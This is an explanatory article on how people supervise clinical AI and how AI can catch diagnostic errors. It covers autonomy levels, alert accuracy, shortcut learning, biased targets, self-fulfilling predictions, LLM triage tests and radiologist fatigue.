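# Human supervision of clinical AI and the use of AI to catch diagnostic errors

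## What clinical AI does and what supervision means

Clinical AI is software that learns from data and that clinicians, hospitals or patients use to predict illness, diagnose it or recommend treatment. In most cases a doctor or nurse reads the output and decides what to do. In a few places the output takes effect without that step. Supervision is any arrangement for checking a decision about a patient before it takes effect, or soon enough afterwards to correct it. People supervise clinical AI, and clinical AI can also supervise people by looking for doctors' and nurses' mistakes.

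These tools are already in common use. ASTP/ONC, the US federal office for health information technology, reported that 71% of US acute-care hospitals used predictive AI with their electronic health records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Among hospitals in a larger hospital system, 86% used it, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. The American Medical Association (AMA) reported in *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026) that over 80% of physicians now use AI professionally, twice the share in 2023.

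### Risk scores, image readers and language models

A risk score is the estimated chance that something will happen to a patient, calculated from facts in the patient's record such as age, pulse, temperature and laboratory results. A common example is the sepsis alert. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that can develop within hours. The software recalculates the score as new results arrive and displays a warning on a clinician's screen when the score passes a threshold. In the ASTP/ONC survey, the most common use of predictive AI was predicting how inpatients will fare, reported by more than nine in ten of the hospitals that have predictive AI.

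An image reader takes a picture and produces a label, a measurement or a mark on the place that looks abnormal. To screen for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye caused by diabetes, a clinic photographs the retina and the software reports whether the patient needs to see a specialist. Clinical AI has spread furthest in imaging. *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* (Angus, Khera and colleagues, 2025) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 1,200 AI tools as medical devices, most of them for medical images.

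A large language model (LLM) is an AI model, trained on text, that can read clinical notes and answer questions in ordinary language. For example, if a patient writes to her doctor that her new tablets make her dizzy, an LLM can draft a reply from her message and record, which the doctor edits and sends. Some products combine functions. The "AI scribes" that Angus and colleagues describe turn a recorded consultation into a note and a bill, and may also suggest diagnoses for the doctor to verify.

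The way to check an AI's output depends on its form. A hospital can compare a risk score with what later happened to the patient, and a second reader or a further test can resolve doubt about an image. A drafted letter has no single right answer to compare it with. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) recommends that reviewers score such text against a rubric and look for missing statements as well as false ones. Omissions are harder to spot than false statements because the reviewer has to know what the record contains.

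### Degrees of autonomy

Software can make more or less of the decision in the same medical task. *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026), the report of a workshop held by the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), describes four levels, using the treatment of high blood pressure as an example.

| Degree of autonomy | What the AI does | What the clinician does |
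|---|---|---|
| AI advises | Displays the trend in the patient's readings | Reviews the data and decides whether to change the medication |
| Every output needs approval (human in the loop) | Recommends a particular change of medication | Approves or rejects each recommendation |
| AI acts while a person watches (human on the loop) | Tells the patient to change the dose, following an approved algorithm | Steps in only if a safety threshold is crossed |
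| AI acts alone | Starts and adjusts prescriptions | Has no part in the decision |

The largest change in supervision is from approving the AI's decisions to watching them. A human in the loop must agree to each decision before it reaches the patient, whereas a human on the loop lets decisions through unless somebody objects. If the responsible doctor is busy for an afternoon, the patient waits for a new dose under the approval rule but takes it under the watching rule.

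Poursoltan and colleagues describe one form of watching, in which the software passes uncertain or exceptional cases to staff, who may also review a selection of its actions shortly after they happen. How well this protects patients depends on whether the software hands over the right cases and whether staff find errors while they can still correct them. Even in the arrangement the researchers call "automated", people still handle the cases that the software cannot finish. The researchers also describe silent deployment, a stage before any of the four levels, in which the software runs on real patients but nobody treating them sees the output.

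Most blood pressure products on the market either give advice or need human approval to act, according to PHTI. Supervised autonomy exists mainly in pilot projects, and PHTI classes fully autonomous prescribing as hypothetical because no FDA-cleared product works without oversight. That judgement applies only to starting and adjusting blood pressure treatment. Software already screens for diabetic retinopathy autonomously, and a programme in Utah lets AI models refill prescriptions. Legal limits vary by task and place.

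How much a clinical AI system can do is separate from how much authority it has. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (2026) gives the example of a system that can do complicated work by itself but has little authority, because a clinician must approve each step before it happens. Two hospitals could therefore run identical software at different degrees of autonomy.

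People disagree about how far along this scale medicine should go. PHTI argues that the full value of AI will come only with the two higher levels. About 120 million US adults have high blood pressure, and only one in four has it under control, although the drugs are cheap and effective. There are not enough clinicians to adjust everyone's dose continuously. On this view, an autonomous tool should be compared with the care patients actually receive, which for some is none. Poursoltan and colleagues do not treat greater automation as the goal, and think that many uses may always need a human in the loop. The shortage PHTI describes is real, but the randomised trials it cites tested tools that left the decision with a clinician, so their good results do not establish what would happen without the clinician's approval.

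The term "autonomous" in product descriptions can mislead readers because it can include AI that needs a physician to act on its output. The AMA maintains the codes that US doctors use for billing, which sort AI services into assistive, augmentative and autonomous, with three levels of autonomous. At the lowest level, the software draws a conclusion and offers options, but a physician must act before anything happens, so there is still a human in the loop. At the highest, the software begins managing the patient, and the physician has to take the initiative to contest it. For questions of supervision, it is more useful to reserve "autonomous" for systems whose output takes effect without a clinician approving the individual case.

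### People checking AI, and AI checking people

All of these levels describe people checking software, but software can also be a check on staff. A sepsis alert is partly that, because it matters most when ward staff have not yet noticed that a patient is deteriorating. The nurse who receives the alert then has to judge whether it is right, so both checks happen within a few minutes.

A safety net, in this context, is an AI tool that checks a clinician's work and raises an alert only when it detects a possible error. An e-trigger is a simpler algorithm that searches health records for signs that a patient may have been misdiagnosed. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) reports that researchers have applied e-triggers to emergency departments and to cancer diagnosis. Health systems can use the results to monitor how often errors happen and to study why.

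When a person and a machine disagree, either may be wrong. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which generative AI and trained staff each extracted hospital quality measures from patient records. In nearly half of the discrepancies, the AI was correct and the staff were wrong. A hospital that treated its staff's answers as correct would have counted those cases as AI errors. Agreement is also hard to interpret, because a doctor who signs an AI draft unchanged may have found it accurate or may have barely read it. Signing a draft after barely reading it is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, without enough checking.

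### Diagnostic error and its scale

The main reason for having software check clinicians is diagnostic error, meaning a missed, wrong or delayed diagnosis. Graber and colleagues, in a definition that AHRQ reproduces, call a diagnosis missed if nobody ever made it, wrong if doctors made another one before the correct one, and delayed if there was enough information to make it earlier. The US National Academy of Medicine's 2015 definition, now the most widely used, also counts failure to explain the diagnosis to the patient as an error.

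Definitions of diagnostic error differ most over the use of hindsight. Graber and colleagues judge a diagnosis by what later became known. Others count only missed opportunities, where the evidence available at the time pointed to the correct diagnosis. The late diagnosis of a tumour that gave no sign until it was advanced could be an error under the first definition but not the second.

The best-known estimate of diagnostic error counts serious harms, which are easier to define than errors. *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023) estimates that 795,000 people in the United States die or become permanently disabled each year after a misdiagnosis, with a plausible range of 598,000 to 1,023,000. About 371,000 of them die.

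The researchers built the figure up from individual diseases. For stroke, they started with about 952,000 cases a year. Clinical studies suggest that doctors initially miss 17.5% of these, or some 166,000, and an estimated 9.8% of all stroke patients, about 94,000 people, suffer serious harm as a result. The researchers repeated this for 14 other diseases, added estimates for the remaining vascular events, infections and cancers, and arrived at 603,000 people seriously harmed. Earlier clinical studies had attributed 75.8% of serious misdiagnosis harm to those three groups of disease, so the researchers divided 603,000 by 0.758 to estimate the total for all diseases.

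Each step adds uncertainty, and the stated range does not include all of it. When the team counted only the principal diagnosis of each hospital stay, the total fell to 549,000. The basic rate of harm per error came from five studies with a combined 374 serious harms, which is little data for a national estimate. The estimate also leaves out patients harmed by treatment for a disease they did not have. Some patients in the total would have been harmed even with a correct diagnosis, and Newman-Toker and colleagues call the preventable share uncertain. Newman-Toker (2025), in *Just how many diagnostic errors and harms are out there, really?*, has since raised the figure to about 909,000 by extending the same method with more recent numbers of medical visits, so the new figure does not independently confirm the earlier one. The evidence supports an estimate of several hundred thousand a year,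 but not one much more precise than that.

The risk of misdiagnosis varies widely by disease. Doctors miss about 1.5% of heart attacks but 62% of spinal abscesses, and about 11% of dangerous vascular events, infections and cancers overall. Most people who see a doctor have none of these diseases, and the chance that any one visit ends in serious harm from misdiagnosis is probably below 0.1%. This rarity strongly affects how often alerts are right when software looks for such cases.

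### How often an alert is right

Three measures describe the accuracy of an alert. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the software correctly flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it correctly clears. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct. This is the measure that matters to the person reading the alert.

If software with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity checks 10,000 patients, 1% of whom have the condition, it flags 90 of the 100 patients who have it. It also wrongly flags 10% of the 9,900 patients who don't, or 990 people.

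| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the condition | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Does not have it | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,080 alerts, 90 are correct. The positive predictive value is 90 ÷ 1,080, or about 8%. In general:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

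Prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition. With the numbers above, the calculation is 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.099), which again gives about 0.08.

Even with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, most of the software's alerts are false when 1% of patients have the condition, because healthy patients outnumber sick ones 99 to 1. If 10% of patients had the condition, half of the alerts would be correct. At 1% prevalence, raising sensitivity to 100% increases the positive predictive value only to about 9%, while raising specificity to 99% increases it to about 48%.

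The harm from these errors depends on the software's degree of autonomy. With a human in the loop, staff must work through eleven false alarms for every real case and may start to ignore the alerts, which is called alert fatigue. If the software started treatment by itself, 990 people would receive treatment they did not need. In either arrangement, the software raises no alert for the 10 patients it missed, so they depend on a clinician who does not assume patients are well because there was no alert.

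A hospital can calculate these figures for its own patients before the software affects anyone's care. Poursoltan and colleagues recommend silent deployment for this, since it shows how many alerts to expect and how many would be correct. If there would be too many alerts, the hospital can raise the alert threshold, which reduces false alarms but usually makes the software miss more patients who are ill.

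## How a prediction system acting alone goes wrong

Clinical AI can do well in testing and still harm patients when no one checks its output before it takes effect. The fault may lie in the data or in what the developers chose to predict. Even a correct prediction can do harm if it changes the treatment. A clinician looking at one patient can notice some of these faults. Others appear only in statistics over many patients, and the statistics hospitals usually collect can miss them.

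Many tests of prediction models report the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients, not whether anybody benefits from the ranking.

### Shortcuts and distribution shift

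Distribution shift is a difference between the patients or conditions in a model's training data and those where the model is used. A shortcut is a feature that accompanies a disease in the training data without being a sign of it. The two often cause errors together, because a shortcut that predicts the disease in one hospital may not predict it in another.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. Their 158,323 images came from three US sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with about 1% at each of the other two sources. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images reached an AUC of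 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

The network could score well without using information from the lungs. The researchers trained a second network to identify the hospital an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. The metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image to show left and right helped identify the hospital, but so did most other parts of the image. The researchers calculated that ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the X-rays at all, yields an AUC of 0.861.

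The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, an account of work by the legal scholar W. Nicholson Price, describes a pneumonia model that did well where its developers built it and failed at other hospitals. In the figures from Zech and colleagues, though, the network did no better at either of its home hospitals than in Indiana, with an AUC of 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within NIH alone. The figure of 0.931 came from combining data from the two hospitals, which had very different rates of pneumonia, so doctors at either one would not have seen that performance.

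A further experiment isolated the cause by varying only how common pneumonia was in samples of 10,000 patients each from Mount Sinai and NIH. When 5% of patients in both samples had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana results rest on only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the exact values are uncertain, but the model did better on the training hospitals and worse in Indiana when the shortcut was more useful.

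If nobody checked such a model, its errors would depend on where it was used. When set to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, the network correctly cleared 71% of healthy patients in the mixed test but only 23% in Indiana. An Indiana hospital that relied on the 71% figure would send more than three-quarters of its healthy patients for tests or treatment. Other shortcuts could lead to missed disease. In many NIH images of a collapsed lung, the patient already has a chest tube to treat it. Zech and colleagues warn that a network could learn to detect the tube, and then miss a collapsed lung in a patient who has just arrived in the emergency department without one.

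A radiologist who looked at that image might well see the collapsed lung, but she would have no reason to suspect the tube and would probably take the system's miss for an ordinary error. The shortcut shows only when someone compares results between hospitals or departments. One network could tell Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays from its ward X-rays every time. Even the researchers had to go through the images by hand before they noticed that the two departments used different makes of scanner, one of which stored its pictures with the colours inverted.

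Researchers have since also measured shift within a single institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a model that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on images from the first year of the pandemic and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution that ran to the start of 2022. Hospitals therefore have to keep testing a model after they install it, even if they tested it beforehand.

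### The wrong target

A model can also predict the wrong thing accurately. Many US health systems use software to choose patients with complex needs for extra nursing and appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained the scores that one widely used commercial algorithm had given to 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year.

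The algorithm predicted the cost of care accurately, but it underestimated the needs of Black patients because it used cost as a stand-in for medical need. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same, $35,541 and $34,059 a year respectively in the top 5% of scores. However, at the score that led to automatic selection for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Health systems spent about $1,800 a year less on a Black patient than on a White patient with the same number of conditions. The researchers point to obstacles to reaching care, lower trust in doctors and discrimination as likely reasons.

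If the score alone had decided, 17.7% of the patients selected would have been Black. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients with sicker Black patients until those at the margin were equally ill, and the share rose to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure depends on measuring health by the number of conditions a patient has, which is crude, but blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney tests also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. In new models trained on the same data, changing the target from spending to active chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group, from 14.1% to 26.7%.

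Doctors reviewed the patients this algorithm flagged, but they corrected only a small part of its bias. They received information about every patient above the 55th percentile of risk and could decide whom to enrol. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Enrolling patients at random within each level of the score would have given 18.3%, and enrolling those predicted to be sickest at each level would have given 26.9%.

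A doctor may notice that one patient is sicker than their score suggests, but one patient cannot show that the scores are too low for a whole group. The system also does not prompt the doctor about patients who score below the 55th percentile. And as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out, the doctor may not know that a low score can reflect years of too little treatment. Finding the error requires comparing many patients with equal scores, using a measure of health that the developers did not train the system on.

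The 2019 findings concern one algorithm at one medical centre, but researchers have since built tools to look for the same fault elsewhere. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, published in 2025, describes AEquity, a method that compares possible targets before anyone deploys a model. In a test on health insurance data, a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, was enough to identify the least biased target. The method still requires someone to suspect that a target is biased, and the data must contain a better one.

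### Treatment hidden in the data

Hospital records show how patients fared with the treatment they received. If doctors treated one group more intensively than others, a model trained on the records may rate that group as inherently low-risk.

The best-known case dates from the mid-1990s, when a US project compared ways to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The plan was to admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients outside hospital. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recount that one method produced readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowered the risk of death. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent people with asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such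 As Health Care*, a conference abstract on the case, notes that asthma patients are at lower risk only if doctors treat them quickly and aggressively. A system that sent them home because of the prediction would have denied them the treatment that lowered their risk.

Testing could not expose the error, because the patients in the test data had received the same intensive care. The project's most accurate model, a neural network, had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The team decided not to use it on patients. They knew how to correct the asthma problem but could not read the network to find out what else it had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received prompt treatment, for example, the network might have recommended sending them home too.

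Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, of whom about 11% had died. They used a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each fact about the patient:

Risk score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart rate) + … + terms for a few pairs of facts

Each f is a curve or a number that a doctor can inspect. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and random forests (0.846), which are harder to interpret than this model. Asthma again lowered the score. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, and the researchers suspected the same explanation. A doctor can see the asthma term and set it to zero, or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk.

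Such a correction may lower the model's test score. In a lecture, Caruana (2022) noted that a model scores well by reproducing these patterns, because the test patients follow them too. He added that the uncorrected model would suit a health insurer. The insurer wants to know what happens to patients under ordinary care, whereas the doctor is deciding what care to give.

A clinician could catch the asthma error in a single case if she saw the reasons for the score, because a claim that asthma lowers risk would contradict what she knows. A low score alone would look plausible for a young patient with asthma. Readable models make this check possible for tables of patient data, and the 2015 results suggest that they need not be less accurate than other models. The check is harder for models that read images. The pneumonia network that Zech and colleagues used had almost seven million adjustable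 numbers, and they describe the available methods for finding out what drives such a network's predictions as inexact.

### Predictions that come true because doctors act on them

Suppose a model flags 100 patients as likely to die, and 60 of them would die if doctors treated them as before. If doctors instead take the flag to mean that treatment is futile and withhold it, 95 die. The share of correct flags rises from 60% to 95% because 35 more people die, and a hospital that judged the model by its accuracy would conclude that the model had improved.

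The AUC is falsely reassuring in the same way. To calculate it, we add 100 patients whom the model does not flag, 10 of whom die however the flagged patients are treated. For a yes-or-no output, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. With treatment as before, the model flags 60 of the 70 patients who die and does not flag 90 of the 130 who survive, so the AUC is (0.857 + 0.692) ÷ 2, or 0.77. The table shows the same calculation for two other responses to the flag.

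| What doctors do for flagged patients | Deaths among 100 flagged | Deaths among 100 not flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat as before | 60 | 10 | 0.77 |
| Withhold treatment | 95 | 10 | 0.93 |
| Treat more intensively, with success | 30 | 10 | 0.66 |

The most harmful response to a model's predictions produces the best AUC, and the most helpful produces the worst. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows when a model can do harm without its AUC falling. It calls a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful if some group of patients does worse than before. However accurate it was on past data, a model is both if doctors used to treat everyone but now treat only patients with a good predicted outcome, and the treatment would benefit both those who still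 receive it and those who no longer do.

In one example, a hospital wants to give fewer dying cancer patients radiotherapy because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and reserves radiotherapy for patients predicted to live longer. Fast-growing tumours shorten life, so patients who have them lose the treatment, but these tumours also respond better to radiation. The hospital therefore treats the patients who benefit least, and the difference in survival between the groups grows, as the model predicted.

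Another common check is whether the model is calibrated, so that 60 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 60% die. In the illustration the model would fail this check, because 95 die. Retraining it on recent patients, the obvious remedy, would make things worse, because the new model would predict a risk of 95% and pass both tests. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, it has not changed any outcome. Either doctors make the same treatment decisions as before, or the treatment makes no difference to the patients for whom the decision changed.

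These results are mathematical and cover a simple setting in which the model uses one yes-or-no fact and doctors previously treated either everybody or nobody. The radiotherapy hospital is hypothetical, but doctors do use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer to avoid treating patients whom they do not expect to benefit. A hospital could also make the opposite error and withdraw a useful model because its accuracy fell. The researchers suggest considering this possibility when interpreting the weak results of one widely used sepsis alert.

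No clinician could detect a self-fulfilling prediction from a single case, because every death appears to confirm it. Accuracy statistics are misleading too. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen clinicians and compares the outcomes of all their patients with those of other clinicians' patients. When they wrote, US and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI still focused on predictive performance.

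Human decisions offer some protection here, even when nobody intends them as a check. If a few doctors override the flag and treat their patients anyway, about 40 in 100 of those patients survive, which gives the hospital evidence against withholding treatment. If an autonomous system withheld treatment from every flagged patient, the hospital would have no such evidence.

### Invented facts, missing context and changing answers

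LLMs can also miss context that should change the advice, answer the same question differently on another day, or state things that are untrue. For example, *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which LLMs confidently described medical images that nobody had supplied.

ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, gives health advice directly to the public, so no clinician sees an answer before the patient does. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well it judges urgency. Clinicians wrote 60 case descriptions, and the researchers presented each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex, or whether relatives played down the symptoms. For each of the 960 versions, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of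 urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department. Three physicians had independently set the correct level.

In cases with one correct answer, ChatGPT Health did best at intermediate levels of urgency and worst at the extremes. In 33 of 64 emergency presentations, or 52%, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. This does not show that it misses half of all emergencies, because all 64 presentations came from two clinical situations, a severe asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes. The asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate set of textbook emergencies, such as stroke and meningitis, none of 128 answers understated the urgency. The test also required a single choice, whereas a real conversation might have included warnings about when to seek help. The results show that advice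 can be reliable for familiar emergencies and poor for those where the danger lies in how the illness is developing.

In explaining one answer in the asthma case, the system described a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign that the patient was not breathing adequately, then dismissed it because he could still speak in full sentences. In another case, irrelevant context changed the response. For a patient who reported suicidal thoughts and had a method in mind, the system showed a crisis line banner in all 16 versions that gave only his symptoms, but in none of those where the researchers added normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on the danger.

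In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots 150 questions about breathing problems in July 2026, then repeated the questions about ten days later to measure consistency. A third of the questions described emergencies. Respiratory physicians graded the 900 answers without knowing which model had written them.

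| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically acceptable answers | 88.0% | 81.3% | 74.0% |
| Answers with a major safety error | 3.3% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Emergencies given too little urgency | 8% | 16% | 22% |
| Questions with consistent answers both times | 94.0% | 89.3% | 84.7% |

The researchers used the public websites and could not rule out that a company had changed its model between the two rounds. This hardly matters to a patient, who receives one answer and cannot know whether it would have been different on another day. Results also depend on the medical field. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports that six LLMs chose the right level of urgency in 89% of cases and generally recognised emergencies, but more often confused routine appointments with home care. Half of the cases in that test were emergencies, so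 a model that classified every case as an emergency would have scored 50%.

An LLM's omissions may do more harm than its fabrications. Wu and colleagues tested 20 recent LLMs and four AI tools made for clinicians on 100 questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, with details altered to protect patients. Panels of physicians rated 4,249 possible actions for the harm of doing something inappropriate or omitting something necessary. Following the advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The clinical tools, which look up medical sources before answering, had the lowest rates of severe harm. Every model did worse when the researchers changed details that should not have affected the advice, a form of distribution shift that can occur without moving to a new hospital.

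These results may overstate the harm, because the automatic grading was strict and often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. Giving no advice at all could have caused severe harm in 37% of the cases, more than any of the LLMs, and that may be the relevant comparison for a patient with no other access to a specialist. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark that scores harm from omissions and harm from wrong advice separately, also found more harm from omissions in all six models it covered, although the LLM that did the scoring was one of the six.

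A clinician can often catch an invented fact in a single case by checking it against the patient's record. An omission is harder to notice because an incomplete answer can read as well as a complete one. Clinicians can detect inconsistency only by asking the same question more than once.

Some developers want LLMs to act alone and pass difficult cases to a doctor. Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, argue against making the LLM responsible for deciding when to involve the doctor, because LLMs are much worse at recognising their own limits than at answering medical questions. They compare the supervising doctor to a school principal who learns of trouble only when a student turns up at the office. The asthma answers in the ChatGPT Health test support their concern, since the advice was to wait even though the warning sign was in the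 text.

### One error in many hospitals

Faulty software repeats its error at every hospital that installs it, so it can affect far more patients than a doctor who keeps making the same mistake in one practice. Obermeyer and colleagues cite industry estimates that risk tools of the kind they studied are applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year. *AI Can Be a Powerful Social Innovation for Public Health* puts the number affected by a single biased algorithm at over 70 million.

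Errors on this scale can still be hard for a single hospital to see. Suppose a model causes one extra missed diagnosis per 1,000 patients, and 200 hospitals each use it on 5,000 patients a year. Each hospital then has five extra misses a year. If it already had about 50, chance alone would typically move that number by about seven in either direction, so nobody there could tell that anything had changed. Across all 200 hospitals, the model causes 1,000 extra misses on top of about 10,000. Chance would typically move that total by only about 100, so pooled data would show the problem clearly.

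Pooling has its own weakness, because a good average can hide a group for whom the model works badly. Doctors across Europe use SCORE2 to estimate a person's ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke. Its developers divided the continent into four regions and adjusted the model to the average risk in each. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* reports that Dutch researchers later found it less accurate for people with low incomes or little education and for people of non-Dutch origin. Hospitals therefore need results for each site and each group of patients, as well as overall results.

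Clinicians at the bedside are poorly positioned to supply this information. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, observes that they can recognise an output that plainly contradicts the patient in front of them, but that routine use of one well-studied sepsis alert did not reveal that its risk estimates had become unreliable across the patient population. Price concludes that regulators should rely less on individual clinicians and have experts audit random samples of an AI system's decisions. He also recognises that many small hospitals lack the expertise and staff to test a model locally, so the hospitals that differ most from the one where a model was developed may be the least able to find out that it does not work for them.

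Asking the same model again is a poor substitute for an audit, because its second answer is likely to have the same faults as its first. When Wu and colleagues had LLMs review medical advice, combinations of models from different companies did better than a single company's models reviewing their own work. The researchers attribute this to models from different companies making partly different mistakes. Hospitals in a region lose that advantage if they all buy the same product.

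## How fatigue and workload lead to missed diagnoses

Tiredness and haste reduce attention, so a doctor may read the same scan differently at different times of day. Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, seem to make more errors late in long shifts. AI software that reads scans gives the same output for the same scan at any hour, so it might help most late in a shift, but this is much less certain.

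### How attention fails

People who watch for rare events tend to get worse at it over time. Radar operators detected fewer enemy ships and aircraft the longer they sat at the screen, a decline that psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton (2019), in *Fatigue in radiology*, compare this with reading scans, which also involves searching for faint signals in a long series of images. They caution that most vigilance experiments gave novices a task lasting up to an hour, so the results may not apply to experts.

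In tests, radiologists also miss a larger share of abnormalities when fewer of the scans are abnormal, probably because they come to expect a normal scan. A software tool's sensitivity does not fall in this way, but a larger share of its alerts are false when abnormalities are rare.

A reader may also stop looking too soon. Radiologists use the term "satisfaction of search" for finding one abnormality and overlooking a second, as when a doctor sees a broken rib on a trauma scan and misses a small lung tumour. Rested readers do this too, but tired eyes or a long queue give a reader more reason to move on.

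Time pressure can cause missed diagnoses even when clinicians aren't tired. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist (a doctor or nurse) passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for growths called polyps, mainly while withdrawing it. A tired endoscopist may overlook a polyp on the screen, but one who withdraws the camera too fast may never bring the polyp into view, and software that marks polyps on the screen can't mark one that never appears there.

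The body clock also affects performance. In laboratory tests, people generally perform better as the day goes on and worse at night, sometimes with a dip after lunch. So if doctors do worse in the late afternoon, the hours they have already worked are a more likely cause than the time of day.

### Radiologists' errors by shift length and workload

Researchers can test the effects of fatigue directly by having radiologists read similar images when rested and when tired. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton review several such experiments. In one, 20 radiologists and 20 residents (doctors training in the specialty) looked for fractures in 60 cases before and after a day's work, and their AUC fell from 0.885 to 0.852. In another, 12 radiologists read bone X-rays during the day and again after a night shift, and their accuracy fell from 0.926 to 0.806.

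Experience may protect against some of the effects of fatigue. When 44 readers searched chest scans for lung nodules, the residents' accuracy fell from 79% to 75% over the day, but the fully qualified radiologists' accuracy did not change significantly. In a study of patients with several injuries, radiologists who had worked for eight hours detected major fractures as well as rested ones did. The fracture, nodule and multiple-injury studies did not test whether the readers who felt most tired made the most errors. Radiologists may also behave differently with test images, which show disease far more often than the images they read on an ordinary day.

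Studies of ordinary work mostly count discrepancies, cases where a later review disagrees with the original report. One study examined 8,062 reports by residents on shifts of more than ten hours. About 2% of reports from the last two hours had a major discrepancy, compared with 1% of earlier ones. *Effect of shift schedule and volume on interpretive accuracy* (Hanna et al., 2018) analysed 2.9 million examinations from a company whose radiologists read scans remotely. Major discrepancies were more common on longer and busier shifts, and later in a shift. The review *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* reports that radiologists' errors peak between 10 and 12 hours into a shift.

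The difference between day and night is much smaller. For X-rays, ultrasound and CT, the same review gives major discrepancy rates of 0.13% on day shifts and 0.14% on overnight shifts. For MRI and CT scans of blood vessels, the rates were 0.15% on day shifts and 0.23% overnight. With samples this large, even a difference of one error in 10,000 scans can be statistically significant.

The number of scans per shift may matter more. *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate* (Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues, 2024) studied brain and spine scans at a US academic hospital from 2014 to 2020. Radiologists there check three randomly chosen earlier scans whenever they start a clinical assignment. These checks and a review of amended reports found 643 errors, or 2.36 per 1,000 scans. The rate was 1.34 per 1,000 on shifts with 19 scans or fewer and 3.03 on shifts with 67 to 90. The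 researchers recommend a limit of 19 to 26 scans per shift.

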